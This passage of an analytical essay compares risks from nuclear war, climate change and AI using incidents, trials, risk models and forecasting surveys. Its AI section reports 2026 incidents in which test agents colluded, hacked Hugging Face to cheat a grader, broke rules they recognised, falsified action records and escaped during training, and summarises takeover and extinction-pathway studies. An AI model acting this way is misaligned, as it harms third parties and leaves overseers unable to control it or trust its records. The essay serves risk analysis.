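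This is a good reason not to treat "unproven" as "safe". It is less useful for ranking risks, because it applies to almost any poorly understood hazard, and Baum does not estimate how large the climate risk is. He also notes a difference in timing that could make warming either easier or harder to deal with. Soot from a nuclear war would clear within years, while warming lasts for centuries. Slow warming gives people more time to adapt but less reason to act quickly.

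### A probability per year and a harm per tonne

Analysts usually estimate nuclear risk as the yearly probability of a single event, and climate harm as the damage per tonne emitted. To compare the two, they have to choose a common unit, such as the expected deaths from one more year of each hazard.

Bressler's central estimate implies that 42 billion tonnes of carbon emissions, about a year's worth, cause some 9.5 million deaths by 2100. His low estimate implies 7 million lives saved, and his high estimate 28 million lost. If every nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia became a full-scale war, multiplying Rethink Priorities' 0.38% annual chance of an exchange by Xia's 5.3 billion deaths would give 20 million expected deaths a year, more than Bressler's central estimate for carbon. If only one exchange in ten became a full-scale war, and the others killed comparatively few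 people, the figure would be about 2 million, and carbon emissions would rank first. Counting only extinction, at 1 in 170 billion a year, would give 0.05 expected deaths a year from nuclear war.

The units also suit different decisions. A minister considering a wind farm can multiply the tonnes of carbon it would avoid by the harm per tonne and compare the result with the cost. She can't do the same for scrapping a warhead, because nobody knows how much that would change the chance of war. If deterrence works as its supporters believe, scrapping a warhead might make war more likely.

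## AI: what incidents, tests and risk models show so far

Analysts can count the years without nuclear war and measure the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. For AI, the closest equivalents are a short list of incidents, a few controlled tests, and models that break an imagined catastrophe into steps. None of these establishes whether AI systems could go from what they have done so far to the much worse things people fear.

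### Choosing a reference class

One could try to calculate a base rate for AI in the same way as for nuclear war. In its general form, Laplace's rule gives the chance that something happens in the next case, if it happened in k of n past cases, as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule only makes sense if the past cases resemble the next one. One year of nuclear standoff is roughly comparable to another, but AI models change every few months. In 2023 most people used AI as a chatbot that answered questions. The absence of a catastrophe that year is very weak evidence that agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, are safe.

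Some people therefore look for comparable cases outside AI. The table applies Laplace's rule to five reference classes.

| Reference class | Bad outcome | Cases | Bad outcomes | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that transformed whole economies | Human extinction | 24 | 0 | 4% |
| Individual inventions | Human extinction | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Death of a tenth of humanity | 3 | 0 | 20% |
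| Other human species that *Homo sapiens* displaced | Extinction of the species | 4 | 4 | 83% |
| Those four and the seven living species of other great apes | Extinction of the species | 11 | 4 | 38% |

*Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists the 24 technologies, which include writing, the steam engine and electricity. The figure of 10,000 inventions is an arbitrary round number. Both rows rest on the same fact, that no technology has wiped out humanity, but the row with 24 technologies gives a risk almost 400 times higher because it counts fewer technologies over the same history. There is no clear way to choose between the counts, since electricity could be counted as one technology or a thousand.

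The species comparison also has problems. Scientists still argue about how far our ancestors caused the extinction of the Neanderthals, since small populations and interbreeding may also have contributed. Evolution shaped both species to compete for food and territory, while engineers train AI systems to do what customers want. But AI systems can make plans, unlike steam engines, so the comparison with past technologies is imperfect too. Choosing between the two comparisons means assuming either that AI will remain a tool, like past technologies, or that it will become a competitor, like another species. That is the main point in dispute, so a base rate can't settle it.

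### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. During the tests, agents attacked Hugging Face, the code platform. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days to reconstruct what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

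Agents with impossible tasks apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program that graded them worked, so that they could trick it. They could already produce the required answers but wrongly assumed that the grader would check how they had got them, so they didn't need the attack even to cheat. Hugging Face's investigators, who worked from a log of the agents' actions, thought the agents were after solutions to the test. The first explanation is METR's, and it is probably better because METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts containing the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. However, the team had to leave much of the reading to other AI models, which it describes as often unreliable.

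The agents' petty motive is only slightly reassuring. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, partly to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in doing so in small trials. As far as METR could tell, they wanted to fool the automated grader and not the people at OpenAI, but a falsified record will also mislead any person who reads it.

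Even within this one incident, the rate of misbehaviour depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Of all the agents that made contact, 58% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were no more than a few per cent of the total. METR studied only agents that had made contact, and these had often been given an impossible task, so its figures don't describe how AI agents usually behave.

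The harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* later reported that the only customer content involved was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in outside specialists.

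At the end of July, OpenAI still had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of this attack, according to Fortune (2026). More cases soon became public. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions agents that entered the statistics service of Medicare (Australia's public health insurer), obtained a research organisation's private data, and altered somebody else's database. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found unauthorised intrusions by its systems.

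Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many times they have lost control of their agents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the claims, and IBTimes UK points out that the 80 losses of control should not be counted as 80 successful attacks. As long as companies choose what to disclose, a rise in the published count may reflect more openness rather than more danger. Researchers who study false nuclear alarms face a similar difficulty.

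### Were these near misses?

The attack on Hugging Face was not a near miss as far as burglary is concerned, because the burglary took place. The entry in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), from a database of AI incidents run by the club of mostly rich countries, accordingly classes it as direct harm to property. (The entry does not represent the organisation's official view.)

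The attack on Hugging Face was a near miss for a global catastrophe only if there was a plausible next step towards one. When Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet missile alarm to be false in 1983, the next step would have been to report incoming missiles to leaders who could fire back. Nobody has identified a comparable step that would have led from Hugging Face's servers to mass deaths. METR did not examine how far the breach extended, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which seems about right. It is evidence that agents can coordinate, break rules they recognise and attack outsiders, but a catastrophe would take much more.

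As with nuclear alarms, it helps to know how the attack ended. A large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment, early on 12 July, and METR couldn't find out why. The remaining agents had found little that helped them with the grader. The only clear safeguard was Hugging Face cutting off their access the next day. According to California's complaint, another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. Both events would have been far more worrying if the agents had been trying to do lasting damage.

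### A trial with 153 novices

Bill Gates mainly fears that people will misuse AI, especially to make biological weapons. Researchers can test part of this risk directly by giving some people an AI model and comparing their work with that of people without one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous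 biology questions switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing novices' success rate or more than doubling it.

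Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these numbers would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues found more signs of a benefit in partial progress. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that the researchers chose after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated the benefit of AI for a typical task as a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

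Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading instructions. Beginners also often couldn't tell when a model had given them a wrong genetic sequence.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 let any beginner make a virus, but weaker evidence about today's models. AI companies have replaced those models several times since, and two new ones came out during the trial. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and people are getting better at it. The trial also tested novices, whereas Gates spoke of small groups, which might include a trained biologist. But the trial made some of the work easier than it would be for a terrorist,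 who would have to find materials and set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Their result still matters for a wider dispute over tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry he needed to build a bomb. The low success rates in both groups suggest that the barrier is real for most beginners. But nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks, and Brent and McKelvey's argument requires only a few exceptions.

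### Models that multiply steps

A trial like this measures only how much AI helps a beginner. To estimate expected harm, risk models combine that measurement with the number of people who would try, how often they would try, and how much damage a success would do.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published one set of models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It covers nine kinds of cyberattack. In simplified form, the calculation is

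expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

AI can change every factor. SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts how much each factor would change if a model reached a given score on standard hacking tests. It also had language models answer as experts. It then ran simulations with different values drawn from the range of answers.

In such a model, experts who disagree moderately about each factor can disagree widely about the result. Suppose 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of criminals, the attempts per criminal and the success rate by 20% each, the loss becomes about $35 million. If it raises them by 50%, the loss is $68 million, and if it doubles them, $160 million. The highest of these three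 estimates is more than four times the lowest.

Cybercrime is an easy case because police, insurers and security firms have records of past attacks, but nobody has such records for an AI takeover. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to calculate the probability of a takeover step by step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, an American foundation. He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

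| Step | Carlsmith's probability | What could inform it now |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | Trends in what AI models can do |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Spending and competition between companies |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than flawed ones that look attractive | 40% | Laboratory tests, which may not carry over to stronger systems |
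| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Incidents, all of them vastly smaller |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Studies of imagined scenarios |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral judgement |

Multiplying the probabilities in Carlsmith's model gives about 5%. A fault tree for accidental nuclear war has the same structure, but it could at least start with the number of false alarms per year, whereas every number in Carlsmith's model is a judgement. Current evidence helps most with the first two steps, about whether companies will build such systems, and least with the fifth, on which a sceptic and an alarmed researcher are likely to differ most.

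Lowering every probability by ten percentage points reduces the result to 1.6%, while raising each by ten points, and the last to 100%, increases it to 12.7%. The reviewers Open Philanthropy asked for their own figures disagreed far more, with answers ranging from well below 1 in 100,000 to more than 3 in 4. By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Some critics think that dividing a scenario into many steps biases the answer downwards, because people are reluctant to put any step near 100% and each extra step cuts the product. The model also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out, for instance, a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus.

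The biology trial offers a rare check on this kind of judgement. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people chosen for their strong record of short-run predictions) forecast a success rate of 12% for the internet group, which had no AI, and 27% for the AI group. The first forecast was about twice the actual rate, and the second about five times. They also expected AI to more than double success, but the main measure showed no sign of this. These forecasts covered a few weeks in one laboratory with models that already existed, so it would be surprising if experts did better on a question about 2070. The forecasts in this trial overstated the danger from AI, but others could understate it.

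### Could AI kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether an AI system could defeat humanity, which can be studied without knowing whether it would ever try to. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in Scientific American that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician was sceptical of numerical predictions of doom. They instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They defined extinction as the death of every human.

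The team examined three means that an AI might use to wipe out humanity. A nuclear attack would most likely fail even if the AI controlled every warhead, because people are too many and too widely spread. An engineered pandemic would come closer, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and the AI would have to find them, including those in isolated places. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, but an AI that controlled enough industry to release very powerful greenhouse gases might make the planet uninhabitable.

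Human extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but not impossible. The AI would need four things at once: the aim of wiping out humanity, control over key physical systems, the ability to win people's help or hide its plans from them, and the ability to keep running after people were gone. People can watch for each of these. The plans would also take time and leave traces, which would give governments a chance to react.

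The finding about warheads is quite solid, since their number doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. The other conclusions are less secure, because three people failing to think of a reliable way to kill everybody is only weak evidence that a far more capable system couldn't find one. The study also considers only extinction, so an AI that killed seven billion people would count as having failed. Carlsmith's model requires only that humans permanently lose power, which might leave many of them alive. RAND's result is therefore a reason to lower estimates of extinction risk, but a much weaker reason to lower estimates of the risk of global catastrophe.

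### Decisive and accumulative risk

RAND and Carlsmith both imagine an AI that deliberately acts against humanity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks this picture leaves out another way AI could end civilisation. She calls the familiar picture the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

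She illustrates the accumulative path with an imagined world in 2040. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in government. A healthy society could handle any one of these problems, but they make one another worse. For example, an unemployed and distrustful public is easier to manipulate, and a government that fears unrest adds more surveillance.

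Under the decisive hypothesis, AI risk can be compared with the risk of nuclear war. A few actors could cause a sudden disaster, and analysts would describe the risk as a probability per year. Years without a disaster would look peaceful, as they have since 1945. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI risk can be compared with carbon emissions, as Kasirzadeh does herself. No single emission matters much, but billions of people contribute and the harm grows with the total. Fraud and deepfakes are part of the danger itself on this view, but mostly a separate problem on the decisive view.

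The pairing isn't perfect, because a hazard can grow slowly and still do its harm suddenly. Kasirzadeh also compares the accumulative path to the build-up of nuclear arsenals, in which each new weapon slightly raises the tension.

The carbon comparison also lacks its most useful part, the harm per tonne, because AI has no equivalent unit. A deepfake of a film star and a deepfake of a president ordering an attack are hardly comparable, and a society can recover from a scandal or pass a law against the next one. Because the collapse Kasirzadeh describes comes at a threshold, the millionth disruption might do far more harm than the thousandth. It would also be hard to tell how much of a decline in trust AI had caused.

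Kasirzadeh offers no probability for either path, and her scenario is a thought experiment. Its early steps are plausible because many have already begun on a small scale. The last step, an unrecoverable collapse, is much less well supported. Societies have recovered from world wars and plagues, so anyone arguing for such a collapse has to explain why AI would prevent recovery. Climate researchers have the same trouble explaining how moderate warming would lead to a global catastrophe.

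If the main risk is decisive, regulators should concentrate on the few companies that build the strongest models, but if it is accumulative, they also have to deal with thousands of firms that use ordinary models.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

People have reasonable grounds to find the record so far reassuring. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and it has caused nothing close to a global catastrophe. The worst agent attack of 2026 exposed a handful of datasets, and novices with AI did no better than novices without it on the main measure of the biology trial. Defenders also benefit from AI. It helped Hugging Face detect the agent attack and analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which the company said would usually take days.

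The objection is that this record comes from weaker systems than the ones people fear. Someone in early 2023 might have thought it equally likely that AI carried no risk of catastrophe and that it carried a constant risk of 10% a year. Four years without a catastrophe should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to about 40%. If the dangerous case were instead a risk of 0.01% in 2023 that doubled every year as AI improved, the risk would exceed 10% a year by 2033. But four years without a catastrophe would be almost certain in that case too, so its probability would fall only from 50% to 49.96%. The record so far therefore makes it less likely that AI is already very dangerous, but barely changes the probability that it is becoming so.

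People could make this argument about any technology that improves, so it needs an independent reason to expect the risk to rise. For AI there are at least two: models are becoming more capable, and the agents of July 2026 did together what METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even if it ran for a long time. Neither reason is enough to work out how fast the risk rises, and the doubling in the example is invented.

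The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI develops quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The experts also warn that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The report came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

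Governments should demand more evidence for measures that require greater sacrifices. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up large benefits, so it needs much stronger evidence than one attack and a six-step calculation. A duty to report every loss of control would require little sacrifice even if AI turned out to be harmless, and the reports would show whether the true number for OpenAI was nearer to 27 or 80.

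## Expert forecasts of the three hazards

Joe Carlsmith's estimate for AI was one philosopher's judgement, and the estimates of extinction from nuclear war came from different people using different methods. It would be fairer to ask the same people the same questions about each hazard. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields including AI and nuclear weapons.

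### How the tournament worked

In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the economist Ezra Karger describes the tournament he planned with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. When the two men looked for earlier forecasts, they found mostly the opinions of individuals, and writers on AI had used "risk" for anything from an annoyance to the end of humanity. The organisers therefore spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive.

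Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read what the others had concluded. Everyone had to forecast the main dangers for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

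Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers paid participants whose teammates voted their explanations the most useful. For the long-run questions, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other groups of forecasters will answer. This gives participants a reason to think hard about other views, but it may also reward guessing the consensus, even if it is wrong.

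Over four months of argument, AI experts' median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times higher. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the academic journal version, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither side had materially moved the other.

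### The ranking depends on the threshold

The table gives the final median forecasts for 2100. The experts are nuclear specialists in the rows on nuclear weapons and AI specialists in the rows on AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
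| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Their figures imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. Several teams pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people live on remote islands and in the Arctic. An AI system trying to kill everyone could search for people in those places.

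The comparison also depends on the date. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5% and of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, and they thought nuclear weapons were ten times more likely than AI to cause extinction by then. They considered AI the more likely cause of extinction only in their forecasts for later decades, presumably because they expected AI to become much more powerful while warheads changed little.

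AI ranked first among the experts at both thresholds, but different groups judged AI and nuclear weapons, which weakens the comparison. The 8% came from 13 nuclear specialists and the 12% from people who study AI. If AI specialists are more pessimistic in general, AI will look worse even if both groups would have ranked the two hazards the same way. The superforecasters' ranking doesn't have this problem, because the same people judged both hazards.

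Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about how a disaster would end than about whether it would happen. Their estimates of the chance of nuclear catastrophe differed by a factor of two, and their estimates of the chance of nuclear extinction by a factor of more than seven. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they mainly disagreed about nuclear winter rather than about the chance of a war. Some participants believed that even an exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a worldwide war would. Similarly, the two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming but differed on what it would do to the world. Experts expected an advanced system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by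 more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

### From probabilities to expected deaths

These probabilities can be turned into expected deaths with one assumption. Let D be the average number of deaths in a catastrophe that stops short of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive,

expected deaths = (chance of catastrophe − chance of extinction) × D + chance of extinction × 8 billion

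By definition, D is at least 800 million. A higher value may be worth trying, because in Lili Xia's model, a war between India and Pakistan with 500 nuclear weapons leaves 2.5 billion people without food.

| Expected deaths by 2100 | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, D = 800 million | 37 million | 44 million |
| Superforecasters, D = 2.5 billion | 104 million | 74 million |
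| Experts, D = 800 million | 104 million | 312 million |
| Experts, D = 2.5 billion | 230 million | 465 million |

AI leads on the superforecasters' figures if D is below about 1.1 billion, and nuclear weapons lead if it is higher. The tournament didn't ask how many people would die in a typical catastrophe, so two readers who accept every forecast in it can still disagree about which hazard is worse. (The method is rough, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

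With D at its minimum, the 0.38% chance of extinction accounts for more than two thirds of the expected deaths from AI implied by the superforecasters' estimates. It is also the estimate for which they had the least evidence. Extinction accounts for only about a sixth of the expected deaths from nuclear weapons.

### Why climate change has no row

The tournament included climate questions, such as on global temperature and the cost of clean hydrogen, but none about a climate catastrophe. The organisers judged that climate change would do its harm too slowly to kill 10% of humanity within five years. They were probably right, since warming would have to kill about 160 million people a year to reach that threshold, more than twice as many as now die each year from all causes.

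But a hazard can do enormous harm too slowly to count as a catastrophe. One that killed a billion people at a steady rate over 50 years would kill 100 million in any five, just over 1% of humanity. Daniel Bressler's model gives about 83 million deaths from heat by 2100 if emissions stay high. If D is 800 million, that is more than the superforecasters' expected deaths from either nuclear weapons or AI. Bressler's high-emission path now looks too pessimistic, and his range is wide. Even so, if the tournament had asked for expected deaths by 2100 from each cause, carbon emissions might have come first. Forecasters had no chance to rank them because the tournament's definition of a catastrophe left them out.

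The five-year limit also means that forecasters can count sudden harm from nuclear weapons and AI more fully than gradual harm. Famine after a nuclear war would mostly fall within the limit. A sudden AI attack on humanity would also count, but the slow decline that Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes would count only if it ended in a sudden collapse.

There were sensible reasons for the tournament to count only a sudden loss of a tenth of humanity. Such a loss is at least easy to recognise. Over a century, nearly every death has several causes, and judges would struggle to decide how many to attribute to climate change. But the tournament's forecasts are not evidence that climate change is the smallest of the three dangers.

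### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across this question and three about standard tests of language models, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

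By contrast, participants overestimated progress in clean technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes. The climate problem therefore proved harder to solve than participants had thought, and the catastrophe questions did not cover it.

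Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both did far better than the public. The typical participant still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, which is a reason to quote medians rather than the most striking individual forecasts.

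The most accurate short-run forecasters did not agree about the long-run dangers. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe were close to zero. In 2024, Karger had expected something like this, because people who were very worried about AI and people who were not had made similar forecasts for the next few years. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after that.

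Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when they had to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, which they thought unlikely. If they expected the technology too late, then by their own reasoning they also underestimated the danger, though we can't tell by how much.

A later project looked for short-term evidence that would change people's minds about AI risk. Its 22 participants were split evenly between a worried group, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and a sceptical group, which put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question, and by Karger's account the two groups understood each other's arguments well. Learning the answer to the best single question that could be settled by 2030 would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point. Both groups thought it about 90% likely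 that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics largely expected the harm to come later. Over the next thousand years, they put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, at 30%, compared with the worried group's 40%.

### Forecasts since the tournament

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the same institute surveyed more than a hundred nuclear experts and a smaller group of superforecasters. This time it defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045. The median expert put the chance at about 5% and the median superforecaster at about 1%. The experts also thought that six policies, including better crisis communications between governments, could together roughly halve the risk. That estimate is more useful to a government than the probability itself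 because it indicates how much action could reduce the risk.

These figures fit badly with those of 2022. Superforecasters in the tournament had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the probability for the lower threshold should be clearly higher, but it is lower. The tournament's five extra years explain little of this. The groups were different and the war in Ukraine was newer in 2022, but the mismatch is still a reason not to read much into a twofold or threefold difference, such as the tournament's 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI.

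More recently, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

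| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Whether these experts consider AI a greater risk than all other causes combined therefore depends on how fast it develops in the next few years.

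The panel had no separate question about nuclear war, and its members disagreed about which risks to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. On the first view, a nuclear war that began because an AI system misread a radar signal would add to AI's share, even though nuclear weapons caused the deaths.

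The threshold greatly affects these forecasts too. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Depending on the threshold it chose, a newspaper could cite the same survey to report that experts expect an AI disaster or that they think one very unlikely.

In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but in spring 2026 they expected faster progress on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030.

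AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences, works on a larger scale but asks for less thought. Its 2023 survey randomly assigned more than 2,700 respondents to different versions of a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses that every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 10% came from the narrowest version, which counted only disasters that happen when people can't control AI. The version that counted all disasters from AI produced 5%. A part can't be more likely than the whole, so the respondents were probably reacting to what the wording made them imagine.

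### Toby Ord's estimates

Many people first saw such estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

Ord could include climate change because his definition has no five-year limit. His 10% for AI is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3% or 0.38%, since a world in which people survived under the permanent control of machines would count as a catastrophe under his definition but not as extinction in the tournament. His 0.1% for nuclear war lies between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put the risk of extinction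 from AI at five times that from nuclear war.

Toby Ord reviewed the risks again in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), where he described the direction of change but did not give a new table of estimates. He thought climate risk had fallen, because the highest emission paths had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For AI, he saw changes in both directions, including fiercer competition between companies and far more attention from governments. He had rated nuclear and climate risk equally in 2020, so his update implies that nuclear risk was now the greater of the two.

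Ord's estimates were one person's judgement on subjects that no one person can master, but they have been influential. The tournament's background material for the AI question listed seven earlier forecasts, of which four were 5% and one was 10%. Karger remembers an expert who defended a forecast by citing Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. If the figures the experts had just read influenced their 3% forecast, it can't independently confirm those figures.

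### Who becomes an expert on AI risk?

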